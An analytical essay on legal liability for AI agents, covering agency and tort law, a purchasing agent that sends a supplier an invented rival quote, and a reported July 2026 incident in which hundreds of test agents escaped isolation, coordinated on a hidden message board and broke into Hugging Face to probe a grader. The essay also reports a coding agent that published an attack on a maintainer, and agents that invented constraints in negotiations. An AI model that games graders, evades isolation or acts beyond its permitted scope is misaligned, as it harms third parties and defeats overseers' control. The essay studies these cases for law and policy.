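Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also use agency law to specify which harms to avoid, but they expect much of the remedy to come from software engineering. An agent that buys something online usually has to go through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the company that runs the API decides which requests to accept. This can restrain an agent more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person. For example, the manufacturer could set its payment system to reject any order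 above a fixed sum. A false sentence in an email is harder to stop this way because an email system accepts any text.

Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to train agents to follow such a duty. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, explains why this is difficult. It describes four groups that shape what an AI agent does: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds it into a product, and the user. Each adds instructions, and the developer's can override the user's. The agent therefore cannot give any one of them the undivided loyalty that Ruth owes her employer. Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous, because the agent would then carry out illegal orders.

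The paper warns that, in practice, users may trust a product too much because it has "agent" in its name. In the purchasing case, the software firm might steer orders towards suppliers that pay it a commission. If Ruth did this, she would breach her duty of loyalty. The paper suggests treating the firm, rather than its software, as the user's legal agent, fully responsible for what the software does. However, the firm can reduce its duties through its terms of service. Some professionals, such as talent agents in California, have duties that no contract can remove, but most services that AI agents provide fall outside those professions.

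### When an agent goes off course

People who want to borrow employment rules for AI disagree about the frolic exception, under which employers aren't liable for what employees do purely for their own purposes. In February 2026, according to Yao, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Its operator had let it write blog posts but reportedly did not review this one. If an employee had published the attack out of spite, the employer might argue it was a frolic.

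DeMott, writing 20 years earlier, denied that the comparison makes sense. A malfunctioning program is like any other faulty machine, and its owner can't disown it as though it were a wayward employee. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar result by applying an employment concept, scope of work, to AI agents. They don't get drunk or run private errands, so it is more natural to treat everything they do as within that scope and hold their providers fully responsible.

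Yao keeps the exception but changes the test. A court would read the log and ask whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether it took a high-risk step without asking. If no such chain exists, the agent has drifted, so the user would no longer be vicariously liable and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. If there is a chain but nobody authorised the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user would usually not be liable for the agent's methods, and the developer or deployer that failed to limit them would be.

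By this test, the purchasing agent did not drift, because lying about a rival's price is a recognisable way to cut costs. The employee would probably escape liability because they set only the goal, but the manufacturer would not, because it deployed the agent and gave it access to email. The test is less clear when one person is both user and deployer, as Heyneman may have been.

Kolt quotes a warning from the legal scholar Matthew Oliver that applies to Yao's contractor comparison. If people are less liable for agents they control less, they can avoid liability by not controlling them. Yao partly answers this by arguing that users who knowingly grant broad autonomy should bear more of the fault. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and failed to keep proper records.

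The test seems more useful for finding the step where a safeguard was missing than for deciding whom to excuse. When an agent drifts, Yao would have the victim rely on product liability law, which often does not cover purely financial losses. A victim who lost only money could then have no claim against either the user or the developer.

### The false quote under three rules

Suppose the supplier discovers the lie and wants its $6,000 back. The table shows how its claim would fare on three theories, the first two under typical American law.

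| Theory | Who pays | What the supplier must prove | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a tool | The manufacturer, if it or its employee was careless | A false statement, reasonable reliance, carelessness and loss | Its $6,000, or cancellation of the sale |
| Act within an employee's scope | The manufacturer, however careful it was | That the lie would be a tort if Ruth had told it in the course of her work | Its $6,000, and possibly punitive damages |
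| Defective product under the EU directive | The software firm, and perhaps the model developer | A defect, a type of damage that the directive covers, and a causal link | Nothing |

**Misuse of a tool.** Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law can handle AI with adjustments, and that talk of vicarious liability for AI agents is misplaced. A deployer is liable for negligence, and the more it knows about the system's limits, the more care it owes. Herbosch measures the required care with the Learned Hand formula, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a manufacturer's AI agent sends suppliers 3,000 emails and one in a thousand contains an invented price, the manufacturer should expect three such emails. At $6,000 each, they would cost suppliers $18,000, so failing to install a $2,000 filter that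 stops most of them looks negligent.

The supplier would probably claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. It can show that it cut its price because of the email, which is easier than proving causation in many AI cases. The manufacturer may reply that an experienced business should have asked to see the rival's quote. Some American states also allow this claim only against companies whose business is supplying information, which would exclude the manufacturer.

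The supplier may have an easier claim under contract law. In most states, a party can cancel a contract that the other side induced with a false statement about something important, even an innocent one. The supplier would have to show that the email counts as the manufacturer's statement, which UETA's attribution rule helps to establish, and that relying on it was reasonable. It would not have to prove that anybody was careless or knew the statement was false. If the manufacturer has already used the parts, a court can order it to pay what they were worth.

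Agency law still applies under the tool theory. The employee who started the AI is an agent of the manufacturer. If that employee used the tool carelessly at work, the manufacturer is vicariously liable in the ordinary way.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for torts an employee commits within the scope of employment. Treating the software like an employee would help the supplier most if everyone at the manufacturer was careful. But the software would have to have committed a tort, and deceit requires a speaker who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Ruth would have known, but it is unclear whether the sub-agent "knew" anything in the legal sense. Offences that require intent raise the same problem in criminal law.

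Kolt cites a solution from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. Courts could ascribe intentions to the software, or judge its conduct by an objective standard, so that nobody owes less care by replacing a person with a machine. A court would decide what the supplier could have claimed if Ruth had sent the same email, and award that against the manufacturer. This looks fair to the supplier, whose loss doesn't depend on who typed the message. However, courts or legislators would have to adopt it as a new rule. The supplier could also sue only the manufacturer, whereas it could have sued Ruth as well if she had sent the email.

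The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would make the software firm liable for a defective product even without fault, and the model developer too if its model was a defective component. As of 5 December 2026, the directive is in force, but member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. An agent that the firm sold in the summer is too early for the revised directive and stays under the 1985 one, which left doubt about whether software is a product.

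Under the new rules, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if the firm refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. These provisions would help a supplier that can't read the agent's log, but the directive doesn't cover its loss. Even a sole trader who lost $6,000 on the same sale couldn't recover it under the directive, because the loss is purely financial. The directive could apply if the agent had sent the trader a file that destroyed family photographs.

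American product liability law would probably not help either. Herbosch criticises it for leaving out economic loss and for usually judging an AI system's mistakes by whether its design was reasonable. Herbosch argues that developers should instead be strictly liable in most cases, except where a well-informed deployer chose to take the risk or where society at large receives much of the benefit. One step would be to class poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

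In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The loss to this supplier is small, because the proposal's power to order disclosure applied only to high-risk AI systems, which a purchasing agent would probably not be, and the supplier would still have had to prove fault. A European supplier now has to rely on its country's ordinary contract and tort law.

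### Borrowing the rules and keeping the tool

Lawmakers can adopt most of these rules while still treating AI agents as tools. They can require a company to select and supervise its AI agents carefully, and they can make it liable for what an agent does whenever an employer would be liable for the same act by a human employee. Neither rule requires the software to be a legal person. Lawmakers would have to abandon the tool view only if they wanted the AI system itself to owe duties, hold assets or be sued.

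Borrowing from agency law somewhat weakens the claim that AI has no agency at all. To decide whether an act served the company's purposes, a court has to interpret the AI agent's steps as means to an end, which no one does with a typewriter's output. But the court can do this without believing that the agent has a mind, just as a program's reply counts as an acceptance under UETA without any assumption that the program agreed to anything.

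The larger risk is that companies will choose whichever description suits them. Calling the system a tool is stricter on users in contract, because they cannot say that it exceeded its authority, while treating it like an employee is stricter on them in tort, because they have to pay even if they were careful. A manufacturer would like to tell one supplier that its agent had no authority to agree to a high price, and another that its software malfunctioned when it invented a quote. AB 316 bars only the defense that the AI acted autonomously, so courts would have to deal with this inconsistency. They could hold the manufacturer to both rules, making it liable for the contracts its software agrees to and for harm caused by false statements its software makes.

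## Offences that require intent, tested on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

Many contract and tort claims don't depend on intent, so a company can owe money for what its software did even if nobody intended it. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent or recklessness, which a prosecutor must prove along with the act. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers without anyone asking them to. The attack is a hard case for the view that AI is a mere tool, because a tool has no state of mind and the people behind the agents had not planned a break-in.

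### The attack and METR's investigation

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of target software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and cut the agents off from the open internet except for one indirect link.

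METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of the attack. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack began on 11 July and wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended.

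METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, not to find the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without exploiting the target, but they believed that the grader would read their records and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the simpler cheat would have succeeded. METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

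OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators also had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July (Rutherford, 2026) and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit discussed below. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Estimates of the attack's length range from under two days to four and a half. The longest probably counts from about 9 July, when the agents first reached the open internet.

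OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

### A state of mind that nobody had

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay start from the four levels of fault in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes. Roughly, people act purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether anyone there was reckless or negligent.

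Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the difficulty to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the long reports on the attack "would read like a criminal indictment", containing the defendant's own confession, if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agrees that the agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but thinks hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to what agents do.

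Ohm's substitution works because the agents noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then attacked it. If a human tester had done the same, the note would be strong evidence of intent. Federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so they could attribute the tester's intent to OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that an employee who hacks another company to cheat on the employer's test isn't acting for the employer's benefit. But if the agents are tools, they have no intent to attribute to OpenAI.

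The tool view's attribution rule therefore makes the break-in OpenAI's act, but it doesn't establish what a prosecutor also needs, that someone at OpenAI intended to break in. Ferguson's claim that agents do what people instruct them to do doesn't establish intent either, because OpenAI had told these agents to hack the targets in the test. This is one of the best examples for critics of the tool view, because treating the agents as tools leaves OpenAI in a better position than if 700 of its employees had done the same thing.

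### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. CyberScoop reports that it may be too narrow for attacks by agents, although many security specialists have criticised it as too broad. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited an unknown weakness to get into another organisation's systems would commit a crime, but the question is more complex when an agent does it.

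A prosecutor would first have to show that the target was a "protected computer". In practice that term covers nearly any computer connected to the internet, so Hugging Face's servers should qualify. The prosecutor would then have to show that somebody accessed the servers without authorisation. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents' access, and treating the agents as tools means that OpenAI accessed the servers.

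The access must also have been intentional, which is hard to prove here. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. If OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI knew those facts while it was happening.

The other elements depend on the clause, and Cohen and colleagues discuss the main clauses. One covers a person who obtains information through the access, which fits agents that were looking for clues about a grader. Another requires an intent to defraud. The agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's own grader, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended to defraud itself. A third requires that a person knowingly transmit code and intend the damage it causes.

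The clause that looks most promising applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could meet this standard by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet. That may well be reckless, but recklessness only covers how the damage was caused, and the person must still have gained access intentionally. A burglar who carelessly knocks over a vase meets both conditions, but someone whose badly fenced dog gets into the house and does the same does not obviously meet the condition of intentional access.

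Hugging Face would face the same problem if it sued under the CFAA. The act lets victims claim damages only for a violation, so Hugging Face would still have to prove intentional access. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 does not help much either. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot remove the statute's intent requirement.

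Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom CyberScoop interviewed, argues that after the third or fourth attack, companies know what their agents can do, so another attack would be at least "knowing". The first company whose agents hacked a stranger could say it didn't know they might. As with the false quotes in 3,000 emails, a company that launches tens of thousands of hacking agents could be practically certain that some will escape, without knowing which ones or where they will go.

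That argument is serious for future attacks but weaker for July, when OpenAI had much less information. The Justice Department's guidance is also still an obstacle, because under it the question is whether the defendant knew the facts about the access in question. A general expectation that agents will break in somewhere may not be enough. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute.

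Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved it. They say a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. But the same document proves that the company knew of the risk, which is one of the two elements of recklessness, so it protects the company only if the precautions it records were reasonable.

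### What the Morris case settles

In 1988, long before AI agents, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It spread through university, government and military computers and disabled many of them, which he had not intended. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. It held that the government had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

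The case establishes that people don't escape liability under the CFAA merely because their program kept running without further direction. Morris did not choose each computer his program entered, but the court still convicted him. A company that told its agents to break into strangers' computers could not defend itself by saying the agents picked the victims.

The Morris case does not settle what happens when nobody wanted the program to enter strangers' computers. Morris wrote his program to do that, whereas OpenAI gave its agents targets inside a test and the agents left it. The comparison would be closer if Morris had written a program to attack his own machines and it had escaped through a network cable he forgot to unplug.

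Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Here too, the company had meant to access the computers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face attack supports a theory of CFAA liability whether one blames "rogue AI" or "human hubris". That conclusion seems too quick, because in both precedents a human had chosen the kind of access that took place. When they wrote in August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent where an AI system caused the intrusion.

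### Three proposals for the missing intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). In a passage that Gervais and Nay quote, they compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. They would hold the people and companies behind the software to an objective standard of conduct rather than ascribe intentions to the software.

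On this approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have run these models in this sandbox with this much monitoring. What the agents "wanted", if anything, would not matter. Judges can already reason this way in negligence cases, but they can't convict anyone under the CFAA this way because the statute requires intent. To convict OpenAI, a court would have to attribute to it the intent that a human in the agents' place would have had. That would be a big step for a judge to take without new legislation, because it would punish a company for an intent that none of its people had.

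Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never judged intent solely by what a person was actually thinking. One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, partly by adding together what different employees knew. Gervais and Nay call an AI system a phantom because it acts in practice but cannot bear legal responsibility, and they would attribute its conduct to an identifiable person or company.

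The paper focuses on the decision to deploy the agents. It does not attribute criminal intent to the agents and, through them, to OpenAI, because punishment requires something that can deserve blame. Developers may be reckless if they know that a system keeps pursuing its goal around obstacles and release it into a risky setting without adequate safeguards, even if they did not foresee the particular harm. Developers who avoid finding out whether a system behaves this way may fall under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

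Gervais and Nay support this with experiments on AI agents, including 100 simulated negotiations. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints not mentioned in their instructions. The setting was controlled, but the results are directly relevant to the purchasing agent. A fraud charge over the false quote would probably fail, because neither the employee nor the managers meant to deceive the supplier. But a manager who had read these results, suspected the company's agent of doing the same and chose not to check would have a weaker defence.

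What OpenAI may have done wrong in the Hugging Face attack is best described as reckless deployment, which the CFAA doesn't punish. Gervais and Nay's suggestion of endangerment offences is therefore more useful in this case. Such offences punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk, whether or not harm follows. A legislature could make it a crime to run a dangerous AI system recklessly without adequate containment. Defenders of the tool view should like this proposal, since it concerns only human conduct. Gervais and Nay add that a broad offence could discourage innovation, and that criminal law should remain a backstop to civil liability and regulation.

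*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that, after harm has happened, a court examine three observable features of the AI system: its goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect the system to its developers, deployers and users, so that the court could divide the blame among them. The paper calls this a "permeable legal fiction" because its purpose is to expose the human choices behind the machine.

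The July agents would score highly on the first two features because they pursued a passing grade for days and planned around a grader that they expected to read their records. For the third, the court would look at the reduced safeguards, the shared system through which supposedly isolated agents communicated, and the monitoring that failed to alert OpenAI.

The third feature seems by far the most useful, because people designed the safeguards and can answer for them. Goal-directedness is an odd substitute for human intent, because when an agent very persistently pursues its own route to a goal, it is more believable that its operators never intended that route. Goal-directedness can still show what the operators should have expected, particularly since OpenAI itself described one of the models in the test as highly persistent. That is evidence of recklessness or negligence, but it does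 not establish the intentional access that the offence requires.

Mukherjee and Chang are right to worry about who gets blamed in the meantime. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A new endangerment offence for AI could have the same result unless the legislature aimed it at the people who decide how to test and deploy a system, rather than at the person monitoring it.

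### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco without relying on proof that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face. The suit invokes a state law against unfair competition, which includes unfair and deceptive business practices, and another that lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or interferes with the community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

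In the complaint, the California Attorney General rejects "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the same paragraph, the state attributes the attack to hundreds of autonomous agents acting together. California therefore describes the agents as autonomous while calling the attack OpenAI's own, much as the legislature did in AB 316.

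Foreseeability plays the role in this suit that intention plays under the CFAA. The state alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. Either failure could support a claim that OpenAI was careless, but the difference would matter a great deal in a prosecution for recklessness, because OpenAI could only have ignored signs it had seen.

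According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this proves depends on when the incidents happened and what counts as losing control. The attack on Hugging Face would look very foreseeable if agents had escaped 80 times before July, but minor failures discovered afterwards would be better evidence of the risk of another attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. A court has to test all of these claims against OpenAI's evidence.

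OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. The complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it may not help much in court, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

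A smaller suit does use a hacking law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access statute. The group wants an order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". The statute covers people who knowingly and without permission cause a computer to be accessed. The word "cause" fits the tool view well, but the claimants must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

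The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR could avoid that difficulty, because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company meant to deceive or injure anyone. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. An unfairness claim would still have to meet the injury requirement that Ferguson stressed in his Rytr dissent. A deception case might be simpler if a company promised the public tighter testing than it carried out.

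### Which claims survive the word "tool"

The table compares the main claims over the July attack under two assumptions: that the agents are tools, and that the law treats their conduct like employees' conduct.

| Claim | State of mind required | If the agents are tools | If they count as employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA prosecution | Intentional access | Probably fails | Could succeed if the attack was partly for OpenAI's benefit |
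| CFAA damages claim | The same, because it needs a violation | Probably fails | Could succeed |
| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care | Survives | Survives, even if OpenAI's own staff were careful |
| Public nuisance | No intent to break in, though OpenAI's knowledge of the danger may matter | Survives | Little changes |
| Deceptive safety promises | Usually no intent to deceive | Survives | Nothing changes, because the claim concerns what OpenAI said |

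Defenders of the tool view can reasonably say that the surviving claims matter most, because they can lead to money, court orders and better safeguards, and a company cannot go to prison anyway. But people who hold this view cannot call the break-in a crime if nobody planned it. That is a real loss if a company can expose strangers to attacks that would be criminal if its staff carried them out, and treat the resulting payments as a cost of research. A statute about reckless testing or deployment would fix this, and legislators could write one while still calling the agents tools.

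Congress has so far focused on who should pay. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used the September hearing to promote a bill making technology companies liable for their agents' attacks. Ohm told the hearing that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law might already apply, but would produce confusing case law for some time. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The July attack might fall outside that proposal, because nobody was hurt and a site for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

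By December the parties disagreed about whether new law was needed. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws. The Republican complaint is plausible for consumer protection, where the FTC needs no proof of intent, but much less plausible for the CFAA, which requires that proof.

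Every claim in the table also depends on knowing whose agents they were. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but the public learned whose they were only when OpenAI came forward five days later.

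## Agent identities and registries

Anyone harmed by an AI agent first has to find out whose agent it was, and a small business would have fewer ways to do that than Hugging Face had. An agent ID could shorten the search. It identifies a particular running agent and often links it to a responsible person or company and to a record of what the agent may do.

Most proposals are for thin identity, which links an agent's action to the human or company behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also covers thick identity, which would identify the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. Thin identity suits the tool view, because a victim who wants to hold a person or company responsible for a harm needs to know which one.

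### Identifiers, credentials and registries

An identifier is only a name, and anyone can copy it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. Two agents built on the same model would then have different identifiers, just as two Boeing 747s have different tail numbers. The identifier can link to information such as the system's safety documentation, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that started the instance or were started by it.

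A credential is a statement about an agent that the issuer signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the issuer wrote the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Someone can still attach a genuine credential to a different agent, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. To prevent that, the issuer has to tie the credential to what the agent sends.

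A public registry is an official list that links identifiers to people or companies. Credentials can't fully replace it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Engineers also use "registry" to mean a directory in which programs find one another. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) surveys these directories, the simplest of which are files listing an agent's name, web address and basic capabilities. Such a directory would help a company find an agent to work with, but it might not help someone sue the agent's owner.

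### An ID for the purchasing agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the most practical account of how an ID could work. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let someone log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Applied to the purchasing agent, with invented limits, the process would go like this:

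1. The employee logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are, using a work account. The provider issues a token (a small signed file) that identifies the employee.
2. The employee registers the agent with the same provider, or the agent product does so automatically. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The employee signs a third token, which delegates authority. It refers to the other two and says that the agent may email 40 approved suppliers and order up to $50,000 of parts, and that this permission ends after 21 days.
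4. When the agent places an order, the supplier's website checks the signatures, the expiry date and the spending limit. If any check fails, the website refuses the order.
5. The main agent starts a sub-agent and passes on part of its authority. The sub-agent may email three suppliers for a week but may not order anything.
6. If the manufacturer finds a problem, it revokes the delegation. Websites that check again will turn the agent away.

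The fifth step is the least developed. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same protocols, would forbid agents to pass on more authority than they hold, require services to check the whole chain of delegation, and let services cap its length. But *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, found no deployed standard for verifying chains of more than one delegation. OAuth 2.0 handles delegation from an employee to an agent well, but not further delegation from that agent to sub-agents and from them to their own sub-agents.

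Revocation also takes effect only when services check for it. If a website checks once an hour, a revoked agent could keep ordering parts for most of an hour. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, so nobody could have revoked it in time. Revocation is better suited to slower problems, such as an agent that lied to one supplier on day 12 and may lie to another on day 13.

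The permissions in the third step could be written in plain English or in a form that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues recommend software-enforced permissions for anything important, because an AI model may misinterpret a phrase such as "sensitive data", or an attacker may cause it to break the rule. They suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into strict rules, which the user then approves.

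Rules like these wouldn't have stopped the false quote, because the sub-agent was allowed to email that supplier. But the ID would have shown afterwards which sub-agent sent the email and which agent had briefed it.

### Who keeps the list and who may read it

Chan and colleagues propose that the company running the AI system, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, issue the IDs. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. Services might limit how often an agent without an ID can use them, but shouldn't block it entirely.

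In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, and the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID alongside its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably have traced the internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save them time.

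Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls for legislation. If AI agents are going to act with great autonomy in markets, Hadfield argues, they need "public, durable, and traceable identification", as other market participants have. The model is company registration, which lets someone who wants to sue a company look up its address for legal papers instead of tracking down its shareholders.

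Hadfield would also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a worker may work in the country, as do banks that fail to check that a business is properly registered. The requirement would spread enforcement across the market and turn the registry into an off-switch. An agent that broke the rules would lose its registration, and it would then have little economic value because nobody would be allowed to deal with it.

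A legislature could require each agent to have a registered person who is accountable for everything it does. But as Hadfield and Andrew Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, and even strict product liability has exceptions for such cases. A victim could therefore learn from a registry whom to sue without being any more likely to win. The supplier in the purchasing case already knew it was dealing with the manufacturer, but it still needed evidence of the lie and a rule that made someone liable for it.

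Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a later design, developed from a workshop in August, that relies less on legislation. An agent registers with a third party, which links it to a legally responsible person and gives it a pseudonymous identifier. They compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets someone trace the owner through the registry. Businesses could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for more, such as the underlying model and the limits of the agent's authority. A neutral party could hold the sensitive details and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm.

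Hadfield and colleagues say that companies could start on this without a new law or government body. That would be quicker, but Hadfield's own article notes that a private scheme can manage relations only among those who join it. If an agent harms someone outside the scheme, that person has not agreed to its terms and may not know which registry to ask.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration on a blockchain. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records defined attributes and offers legal protections as a reward for joining. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment, and a contract for settling disputes. Basic registration would give the supplier somewhere to direct its complaint, and full registration might also give it a way to recover its $6,000.

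| Proposal | Who keeps the record | Who can learn the owner's identity | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The company that runs the AI system | That company, and authorities that obtain its records | Perhaps for high-stakes services |
| South and colleagues | An identity provider | Services that check the agent's tokens | No |
| Hadfield | A public registry set up by law | Anyone who needs to serve legal papers | Yes |
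| Hadfield and colleagues | A third-party registry | Businesses with permission, or others through legal process | Not at first |
| Werbach | A blockchain registry | Depends on how the registry is set up | No, but registration brings benefits |

### What exists now

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that China has built to link each agent to a verified person or company without telling businesses who that is. The owner proves their identity once, through a Ministry of Public Security service, and then links each agent separately. The ministry knows who the owner is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym goes with each agent but not who is behind the pseudonym. A website receives only confirmation that the agent has a verified owner.

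A legal authority can identify the owner only by compelling both bodies to hand over their halves. He and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on institutions, and that no mathematical barrier would stop a state that can compel both bodies. They also have a stake in the system, since some of them work for the State Information Center and for the body that issues the agents' addresses. Their paper came out before the public launch, due in the third quarter of 2026, and contains no performance data.

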